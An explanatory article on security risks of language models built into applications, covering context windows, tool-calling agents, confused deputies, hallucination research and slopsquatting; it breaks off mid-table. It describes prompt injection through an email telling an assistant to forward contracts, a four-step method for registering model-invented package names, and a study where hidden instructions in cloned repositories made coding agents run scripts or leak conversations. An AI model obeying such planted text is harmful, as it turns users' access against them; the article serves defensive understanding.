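# Security risks from the design of large language models in deployed applications

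## What does the model do inside an application?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Software companies have built LLMs into mail assistants, coding tools and customer-service systems, where other code acts on the predicted text, for instance by sending a message, running a command or changing a database entry. Some of the security risks of these products come from how the model works, others come from what the surrounding software allows the model's output to do, and many arise only from the combination of the two.

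### Tokens, weights and the context window

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each represented by a number. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format of its open gpt-oss models, shows the sample reply "2 + 2 = 4." as eight tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The digit 2 is 17 both times, and the full stop is 13. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model chooses one, appends it and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. This is called next-token prediction, and the model does nothing else, whether the output is a poem or an order to pay an invoice.

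The computation uses the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts them until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. After that they stay fixed, even during conversations with users. Information specific to a user, a company or the current day therefore has to reach the model as text. That text must fit in the context window, which holds everything the model can read in one call and has a size limit measured in tokens. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, even the descriptions of functions that a model may request count against the limit, and developers pay for them as input.

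An application normally hands over this text as a list of messages, each with a role. Harmony has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (results returned by a function). Code has to flatten this list before the model can process it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) calls the formatting rules for this step a chat template and describes the result as a single stream of tokens. The template uses special tokens to mark where each message begins and which role it belongs to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines these as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of meaning. In harmony, token 200006 opens a message and token 200007 closes it. Both appear in the same list as the 17s and the 13, and the model learns in training to treat what lies between them as one message.

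The developer's standing instructions go at the start of the context window, and most developers call them the system prompt. Harmony, however, puts these instructions under the developer role and uses the "system" message for other information, such as the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff date.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their mail, search internal documents, remember their preferences and send messages. Ingrid, who works in purchasing, asks it to check whether the supplier Halden has confirmed Thursday's delivery and, if so, to tell the warehouse.

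Ordinary code first checks Ingrid's login and loads a note that she likes short messages without a greeting. The note comes from a memory store, a database outside the model where the application saves text for later sessions. The code then searches the company's documents using the words of her question, finds the warehouse's receiving procedure, and copies the paragraph on how much notice the warehouse needs. Fetching documents by search and placing them in the context window before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

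The code now joins everything into one sequence, in an order that varies somewhat between suppliers. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. OpenAI's harmony format puts the developer's instructions before the tool definitions. Ingrid's question comes near the end in both.

The first call to the model returns a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is a short piece of structured output containing the name of a function (search the mail) and its arguments (the words "Halden delivery"). Anthropic writes in *How tool use works* that "The model never runs anything on its own." The application's code extracts the arguments, runs the search with Ingrid's access rights and finds three mails. The model receives only the developer's description of the search function and whatever the function returns.

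For the second call, the code sends the whole sequence again with the tool call and the three emails added at the end, because the model retains nothing from the first call. Anthropic offers a cache that stores the processed beginning of a sequence, for five minutes by default, and charges a tenth of the normal input price for reusing it. Caching saves computation, but the output still depends on the full text.

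One of the mails confirms Thursday. The model returns another tool call, this time for the function that sends messages, with the warehouse's address and a two-line text. The code sends the message and adds a note of success to the sequence. On the third call the model returns plain text for Ingrid, and since this contains no further tool call, the loop ends. An application of this kind, in which a model chooses a series of tool calls and reads their results, is an agent. At the third call its context window holds the following, from beginning to end:

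| Part of the sequence | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools: search mail, save a preference, send a message | The developer |
| System prompt | The developer |
| Saved preference about short messages | The model, in an earlier session, from something Ingrid typed |
| Paragraph from the receiving procedure | Any colleague with editing rights |
| The request | Ingrid |
| Tool call: search the mail | The model |
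| Three mails | Halden, or anyone else who knows Ingrid's address |
| Tool call: send a message | The model |
| Note that the message went out | The application's code |

The emails and the receiving procedure are untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the developer or the user could have written. The model receives them in the same sequence as the developer's instructions.

The developer decides how much of each action depends on the model's output. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in values that the code already has. If the user has picked an order from a menu, for example, the refund function should take no arguments, and the code should supply the order number. OpenAI offers this as general good practice, but it also helps security because the model can't supply a wrong order number. In Ingrid's assistant, the function that sends messages could accept any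 address the model produces, or the code could check each address against the staff directory and refuse any that aren't listed. Such a check is a deterministic control, a rule that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs.

Developers can also give up some of this control. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers. A single request may trigger several searches before the application receives any response or record of what ran.

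### Trust boundaries and confused deputies

Two ideas from ordinary software security, both much older than these products, help to describe what can go wrong in such a loop.

MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program. Data on one side is untrusted, the program trusts data on the other, and validation code is meant to let data cross safely. In MITRE's example of a violation, a web application takes a username from an incoming request and stores it in the session record before checking that the visitor has logged in. Other parts of the program rely on the session record, so a visitor who sends someone else's username could pass for that person.

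MITRE rates automated code analysis as highly effective at finding such mistakes, because an analysis tool can follow a value from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. One such check, GitHub's *Trust boundary violation*, looks for values that pass from a less trusted context to a more trusted one. In Ingrid's assistant, that path runs through the model, which takes in Halden's mail together with everything else and produces a tool call. No line of code records which words of the input led to that call.

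A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to its home directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing information.

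Hardy argues that the compiler got its authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission on its home directory, and had no way to keep them apart. It was allowed to write to the billing file even though the user was not. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, which he could do only if he had one himself.

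Ingrid's assistant is in a similar position. It has her access to the mailbox and permission to send messages, but text from strangers can influence how it uses them. Suppose one of the three emails contained an instruction to forward her recent contracts to an outside address, and the model's next output was a matching tool call. Without a check on addresses, the code would carry out the call with Ingrid's rights. This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow the instructions of the person who wrote it against those of the developer or user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends treating it as a confused-deputy problem. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he regards LLMs as "inherently confusable" because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction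 between instructions and data. He thinks designers can lower the risk and limit the damage but should not expect to remove the cause.

### Which risks belong to the model?

Another of Hardy's observations about the compiler also applies to LLMs. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory. Someone reading the code could not have found the fault without knowing about that decision, made elsewhere.

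The equivalents of the compiler's code are a handful of properties that the model has whatever anyone builds around it:

- The model generates each answer token by token and does not look it up in a store of records.
- Its claims have no origin that a reader can check, since any source it names is predicted text as well.
- Nothing built into it ranks one part of the context window above another.
- It is stateless, which means that it keeps nothing from one call to the next.
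- Its knowledge stops at the training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing.

OpenAI does describe an order of precedence among harmony's five roles, from the system message at the top to tool results at the bottom, which the model applies when instructions conflict. But the model learned this order in training, so it only makes some outputs more likely than others. No mechanism enforces it the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

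A developer decided how most of the rest of Ingrid's assistant works. The developer let mail from outside the company enter the context window, gave the search her full access rights, had the application save preferences, and allowed messages to go out without her confirmation. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) use the term "large language model system" for the model together with the retrieval components, memory stores, tools, monitoring and human operators. They argue that the vulnerabilities are best understood as failures of information flow, provenance, privilege and state across that system. They note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that may write to a database.

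Some risks come from the model alone. Natanzi and Tang also list attacks that recover private passages from a model's training data, which require no tools, and a person can act on a false answer from a plain chatbot. But in a product like Ingrid's assistant, decisions about the software around the model determine how much harm many of the risks can cause. For example, a memory store can carry a planted instruction from Monday's session into Tuesday's, which a stateless model cannot do by itself. If the developer removed the function that sends messages, a hostile email could still distort the summary Ingrid reads, but it could not use that function to write to her colleagues. Ingrid would then have to tell the warehouse about Thursday herself.

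## How does predicting text differ from looking up a record?

Two different operations produced the reply Ingrid got about Thursday's delivery. Ordinary code searched her mailbox and returned three stored messages, character for character. The model then generated a sentence by computing probabilities for tokens. A fetched record and a predicted sentence can look the same on screen, but a database gives security engineers several guarantees that predicted text lacks.

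### The probability of a text

A language model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of the second token when the first is already there.

Suppose Ingrid asks when the contract with Halden ends. The search finds no copy of it, so the context window contains nothing on the subject. The true answer is June 2027. With invented numbers, the model's probabilities after the words "The contract ends in" could be these:

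| Month | Year, given that month | Probability of the date |
|---|---|---|
| December (0.50) | 2026 (0.60) | 0.30 |
| December (0.50) | 2027 (0.40) | 0.20 |
| June (0.30) | 2027 (0.70) | 0.21 |
| June (0.30) | 2026 (0.30) | 0.09 |
| March (0.20) | 2027 (1.00) | 0.20 |

"December" is the most probable token because many contracts in the training text expire at the end of the calendar year. Software that always takes the most probable token writes "December" and then "2026", which is wrong. No step in the computation compares a date with the contract.

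Many products instead sample the next token, drawing it at random according to the probabilities. Ingrid would then get the right date about one time in five. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, December's share rises from 50% to about 66% and June's falls from 30% to 24%. At a temperature of 2, the shares are about 42% and 32%.

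Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that low temperatures usually give accurate but repetitive text, while high temperatures give more variety and more errors. This holds when the most probable token is correct. In Ingrid's case, a lower temperature only makes the wrong month come up more often.

Developers can't always choose the temperature. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) ran its local text-generating models at a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, a starting number that makes the random draws repeatable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects any value for temperature, top-k or top-p (the last two limit the draw to the most probable tokens), so the study had to use the provider's default sampling for that model.

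### What a database query guarantees

The table compares a query to a company database with an answer that a model generates from its weights alone.

| | Database query | Generated answer | Security function that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not found" result | A missing record gives an empty result | Some next token is always the most probable | Refusing unknown names and accounts by default |
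| Origin | The value sits in a known row, often with a change history | All the weights contribute at once | Audit trail |
| Exactness | The stored characters come back unchanged | Any single token can differ | Integrity checks |
| Repeatability | The same query on the same data gives the same result | Sampling can change the result | Testing, and reconstructing incidents |
| Per-user access rights | Code can return a row to one user and withhold it from another | The same weights serve every user | Authorisation |
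| Deletion | An administrator can remove the row | The fact has no row of its own | Erasure, and withdrawal of leaked or outdated data |

Much of the harm arises because a language model has no "not found" result. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A staff database without an entry for him would have returned nothing each time, and the code that sent the query could have stopped there. Payment software does this when it finds no record for a supplier and refuses to pay. Without such a stopping point, a model can also name software packages that nobody has published. The five models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) did so in 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions.

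The three birthdays also show that a language model can give different answers to the same question. Databases change too, but an engineer can usually restore yesterday's data and rerun the query to get the same result.

A value's origin and exactness matter most when something has gone wrong. If a company pays the wrong bank account using a number from a database, an auditor can find the row that held the number and the person who last edited it. If a language model generated the number from its weights, the auditor has no such row to check. An account number with one wrong digit also looks as convincing as the correct one.

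Access rights and deletion both fail because the weights have no separate entry for each fact. If Ingrid's company trained a model further on its personnel files, it could decide who may use the model, but it could not attach a permission to one salary inside the weights. If a former employee asked the company to erase his file, an administrator could delete the document from storage, but whatever the model had learned from it would remain until someone retrained or altered the model.

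A developer can recover most of these guarantees by having the application perform a real lookup. In Ingrid's assistant, the mail search runs with her access rights, returns exact text and can return no results. The guarantees hold only until the record enters the context window, because what the model then writes about the record is again a prediction.

### Models do store facts and copy text

A model that predicts text can still contain knowledge. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* correctly contrasts predicting plausible continuations with retrieving verified facts, but the most plausible continuation is sometimes also true, as it is for "The capital of France is". Kalai and colleagues observe that models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which appears many times in the training data.

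*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier work that traced factual recall to the model's MLP sublayers, which process each position in the text separately. Other work found that some attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, copy from earlier in the context. If Halden's mail contains the word "Thursday", these heads can push the probability of "Thursday" in the reply close to one.

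A developer can therefore expect a model to copy a date or an order number from a short email correctly nearly every time. That may not be reliable enough for an account number, but a few lines of code can check that the number in the reply also occurs in the email. The same ability to store text is a risk when the training data contained private information.

### Which facts come out wrong

Some facts are much more likely to come out wrong than others, and Kalai and colleagues derive which ones from a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid. They imagine a test in which half the examples are valid texts, with the frequencies they have in the training data, and half are errors picked at random from all plausible false texts. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. With |E| for the number of plausible false texts and |V| for the number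 of valid ones, a text passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let M be the share of the test that the model gets wrong, and G the share of false texts among those it generates. Then:

G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know." The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training data better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

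The factor of two comes from comparing the test with generation. A false text that wrongly passes accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the test, since all the errors together make up half of it. The model generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. A model that gives valid texts too little probability also generates errors. If some share of real text falls below the threshold, about the same share of a calibrated model's output does too. Valid texts can make up only a little of that output, so most of it is errors.

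For spelling, M is close to zero because the pattern appears repeatedly in the training data, and the formula then predicts no errors. The birthdays of private people follow no pattern that a model could learn, so if the training data doesn't contain the dates, M approaches one half and G approaches one.

Many facts lie between these extremes because the training data contains them exactly once, for instance in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples with such facts the singleton rate. It estimates how much the data has missed, an idea they trace to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a collection occur only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will probably be new. They show that a calibrated model should get at least about that fraction of birthdays wrong.

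For birthdays, the exact bound is the singleton rate minus 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the guaranteed error rate is about 18%. With 10,000 examples and the same singleton rate, the correction for N alone is 90 percentage points, so the bound gives no guarantee. The bound also assumes that the training data contains no errors, each fact has one wording, and no fact gives a clue to another. Kalai and colleagues expect real data to produce more errors.

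Some frequent errors have other causes. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network represents a list of titles less reliably than a database does. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, giving two or three instead of one. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out letter by letter, counts correctly.

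### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be useful and truthful, and this stage could teach it to write "I don't know". The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. They answered with a statistical term, an investment fund and a group-buying service. All three answers were wrong, and none of the systems declined to answer for lack of knowledge.

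Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers measure progress. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. When that answer earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right still earns p points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

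They propose subtracting points for mistakes and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and a right one earns one point, guessing raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for example, a mistake loses three points. An organisation could do the same with its own assistant, setting a much higher t when the answer is a bank account number than when it is a restaurant tip.

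The 2026 version tested how a simple safeguard fares under ordinary scoring. Each model answered each of the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below were calculated by subtraction from the published scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
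|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut mistakes by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. All four would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering. These results support the claim that scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. They are weaker evidence that scoring explains why today's models guess, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under different rules.

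### Are hallucinations inevitable?

The lower bound applies to models that are well calibrated, as measured by δ, and Kalai and colleagues expect this of models fresh from pretraining. They give an example of another kind of system that never hallucinates, a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else but is not very useful. OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable in its web article about the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, arguing that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

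Mohsin and colleagues claim to prove the opposite. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number outputs. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. They add that some problems, such as determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop, have no general method of solution.

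The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as a hallucination. In the numbered-list argument, even a model that outputs "I don't know" counts as hallucinating, because its output differs from the answer defined as true. If abstaining is acceptable, the argument shows only that no model can answer everything, which Kalai and colleagues also believe. The argument gives no estimate of how often a model will be wrong about delivery dates. For security, it is more useful to know how reliably current models abstain when they should.

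### How well do models abstain?

Nguyen and colleagues examined token scores in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Some of their test questions had no answer, for instance because the researchers had removed a necessary document. Before the model produced its first token, they compared the highest score among tokens that could begin an answer with the highest score among tokens that could begin a phrase like "I don't know". They call the difference the commit-abstain margin. Its sign matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

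The margin partly separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the larger margin about 81% of the time. But on average the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP sublayer an adjustable gate to find out which parts of the model produced the margin. They trained the gates to widen the margin on answerable questions and narrow it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate open in one run and closed in another. The components whose gates resisted this push mattered for the outcome, and they made up a median of 5.2% of the total. Those that promoted answering were generally in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

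Strengthening the abstaining parts by a moderate factor reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but unnecessary abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate network that read the activity of those parts did better, raising the share of correct answer-or-abstain decisions by 12.2 percentage points, to 81.4%, and cutting unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%. The method needs access to the model's internal values, which customers of a closed commercial model don't normally have. The study also doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as the date of Ingrid's contract.

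Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, studied those cases in the open model Qwen3-14B. They trained a separate selector to estimate whether a proposed answer was correct and to release it only if the estimated confidence exceeded a chosen threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter using the original model's own confidence released answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, for which the selector had not been adjusted, it still scored worse than a system that always abstains. Training the answering model itself did not consistently improve results.

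Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, give figures for the large commercial models of late 2026 in a narrow field. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, each with an option to abstain, and put them to eight models three times. In a second version, they replaced the correct option with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only right response.

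When the correct option was present, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained in 0.2% of cases. Two Gemini models abstained in about 6%, three Claude models in 36.1% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra in 63.0%. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. Astra's rate rose the most, by 11.1 points, but it still picked a false option about a quarter of the time. Sol's and Terra's rates started near zero and rose by less than Astra's, so both must have picked a false option in more than 88% of cases.

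Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as false whenever the correct option is on the list. A model that doesn't know the answer would be right to abstain even then, so Astra's 63% may partly reflect sensible caution. The small change after the correct option was removed is harder to justify, and it suggests that the models differ more in how readily they answer in general than in how well they detect that every option is false.

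Single headline rates are easy to misread for similar reasons. The blog Live in the Future cites a knowledge test by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. These figures can't both be shares of all the questions, so the hallucination rate must exclude at least the questions that the model answered correctly.

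### What variable output means for security testing

A model that samples its output can pass a test and then fail the same test a minute later, whereas a correct check in ordinary software that stops an attack will stop it again under the same conditions.

An attacker who can send mail for free can repeat a request many times and may need only one success. If each try independently has probability p of making the assistant produce an unsafe tool call, the chance of at least one unsafe call in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, that chance is 9.6% after 10 tries, about 63% after 100, and 95% after 300.

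One clean run gives a tester almost no information about rare faults. Even 100 runs have a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs. If all 100 are clean, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 3%.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which may not be true. With a fixed seed, or at a temperature near zero, every try may return the same output, so repeating the prompt adds nothing. The fault rate can also vary between prompts. If 1% of prompts always trigger the fault and the rest never do, the average rate is still 1%, but repeating one randomly chosen prompt 100 times finds the fault only 1% of the time, while trying 100 different prompts finds it 63% of the time. Wilcox and colleagues accounted for this kind of dependence by grouping the responses to each question when they calculated the uncertainty of their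 results. A tester can do something similar by repeating each of many different prompts and reporting the results for each prompt separately.

The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who reads each reply and revises the next prompt accordingly can raise p as he goes, which makes 100 such attempts more dangerous than 100 random ones. Testing with a fixed list of prompts won't measure this increase.

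Agreement between repeated outputs doesn't prove that they are correct either, given DeepSeek-V3's ten wrong counts of the letter D. When a test produces an unsafe tool call, the tester should save the complete context window and the output, because sending the same request again may not reproduce the call.

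## What can attackers do with names that models invent?

A mistake that a model reliably repeats is especially dangerous when it is the name of something software can download. An invented name is one that a model gives for a package, repository, skill or web address when nothing legitimate exists under that name. On many public platforms, anyone can claim such a name and publish a file under it.

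The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker asks a model many ordinary questions, such as which package can read a certain file format, and collects the names in its replies.
2. He looks the names up in the public registry and keeps the missing ones that came up repeatedly.
3. He registers one of them and publishes malicious software under it.
4. A developer later asks a similar question, receives the same name and installs the software, or an agent installs it through a tool call.

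The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or the victim's computer. For software packages, the attack is called slopsquatting, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It resembles the older practice of typosquatting, where attackers register misspellings of popular names and wait for people to type one by mistake.

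### Why repetition matters more than the error rate

Suppose 1,000 developers ask a model the same question, and it invents a name in 20% of its replies. If the invented name is always the same, 200 developers receive it, and an attacker can reach all of them by registering it. If the model invents a new name each time, the error rate is still 20%, but a registered name reaches at most one developer.

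Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, measured how often models repeat the same invented names when they recommend agent skills. A skill is a small bundle of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The researchers gave seven systems 500 prompts, ten times each, and identified the invented name each system gave most often for each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name in 7.8 of the ten runs on average, and in all ten runs in 53% of cases. Open models repeated theirs only 1.5 to 2.0 times.

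An attacker who registered the 25 names that Sonnet invented most often would have covered 63% of its invented recommendations in this experiment, and 50 names would have covered 96%. For all seven systems together, 500 names would have covered 57%. These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve, because they were measured on the same 500 prompts that produced the names, and real victims will ask other questions.

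Changing the temperature made little difference. For one skill, GLM-4.5 gave four different wrong names at different temperatures and never the right one. Yuan and colleagues found that many invented names describe a task, such as "text-editor-tool", while others borrow the name of a familiar product. About 15% of the 5,669 invented skill names were also the names of real packages in the main Python or JavaScript registry. An attacker can therefore claim a name in one place even when it belongs to a real package elsewhere.

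### Packages

Python developers install most shared code from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers from one called npm. Anyone with an email address can publish to either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. In the standard measurement of invented package names, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 across 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers collected 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

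Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, repeated the study with five newer models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. He gave the original prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 and obtained 199,840 replies. In the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented names, and 2.2% to 3.4% of replies contained at least one. For DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, 4.8% of package mentions were invented names, close to the rates for the commercial models. Smaller open models may still do much worse.

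All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach customers of four companies. Churilov suspects that the models share these names because tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name and all the companies train on similar tutorials. But attackers can't register every name on the list. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation. When PyPI's security team checked an earlier list of more than 100 PyPI names, it found that PyPI's rules left only 41 open to registration.

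The first three versions of the paper gave higher figures, 4.6% to 6.1% of mentions and 127 shared names. Churilov had compared the names with lists of packages from 2025, so he counted some newer packages as invented. He had also treated import names as package names. For example, a Python program that uses the package PyYAML correctly contains the line "import yaml". For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions, 189 of them import names. For the fourth version, he checked every name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds.

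*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that some earlier evaluations had mistakenly counted modules that come with the programming language as invented packages. For Python, this raised the measured rate of invented packages by up to 9.4 percentage points.

Churilov accidentally published his list of shared names on 30 April 2026, and it stayed online until November, which let him test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. By then, someone had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each group. The comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. One of the 25 new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. He did not inspect the contents of 22 of the other 24, and some registrations may come from researchers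 or defenders. The low rate suggests that attackers were not yet registering these names in bulk.

At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the tests began. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with placeholders that prevent attackers from reusing the names, and PyPI had removed the other ten. A model can therefore still recommend a package after the registry has removed it as malicious, though the packages' history doesn't show why the attackers chose those names.

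*What is Slopsquatting?*, an article by Durnas for the security company Aikido, describes two cases that suggest how many people might install such a package. In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept suggesting a Python package called huggingface-cli, although the real tool was installed under a different name. He uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

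The other case is unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name resembles that of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas considers the case consistent with slopsquatting but says Aikido can't prove what the attacker intended. Some of the downloads may also come from old documentation or other packages that depend on it.

### How react-codeshift spread to 237 repositories

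An invented name can also spread because people copy it, even if no model ever produces it again. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, describes such a case in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. While searching public code for commands that run npm packages nobody had published, he repeatedly found the name react-codeshift, which looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

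Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift to a single change to a public repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 skills written by a language model, at least two of which told agents to run react-codeshift. Other developers copied the repository, one of them into more than 30 of his own projects, and someone translated the instructions into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories.

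Eriksen published a harmless placeholder package named react-codeshift. It was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which is normal for a new package because automated scanners and mirror sites fetch it. Such downloads usually stop after that, but react-codeshift continued to receive between one and four a day over the following five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents carrying out the copied instructions, which is reasonable, but download counts don't identify who requested a package. He reports no victims, and none of the affected repositories was a major project.

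### Repositories

A GitHub repository's address combines its owner's account name with the repository name, as in kavishdevar/librepods. Developers tend to remember only the repository name. If a developer tells a coding agent to "clone librepods", meaning to copy the repository to their computer, the model has to supply the owner. If it supplies an account name that nobody has taken, an attacker can register that account and put a repository called librepods there.

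Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a command to clone each of 15 repositories. Each model received each request 100 times and had no search tool. Five repositories were famous and created between 2013 and 2018, and the other ten were created in 2025 and were popular at the time of the study. The models gave the wrong address in 0.9% of replies about the old repositories and 92.4% of replies about the recent ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never gave the right owner. The models probably did worse on the recent repositories because most of them appeared after the models' training cutoffs.

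Attackers can exploit only some of these errors. Many replies named an account that already belonged to someone else, and some contained a placeholder such as "username". Of the replies about recent repositories, 27% gave an address that an attacker could have registered.

Those addresses often followed an easily guessed pattern, with the project's name also used as the owner's name. All six models produced such addresses, so an attacker could register them for newly popular projects without querying a model. In a separate test with librepods, five of the six models answered librepods/librepods more often than any other address. Four of them gave it in 76% to 87% of replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16%.

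The researchers then registered that address and asked six coding tools to clone librepods. They also measured whether instructions hidden in the fetched files could make a tool run a harmful script or misuse its built-in functions, for example by sending a summary of the conversation to an outside server.

| Coding tool and model | Purpose of the hidden instructions | Fetched the planted repository | Carried out the instructions |
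|---|---|---|---|
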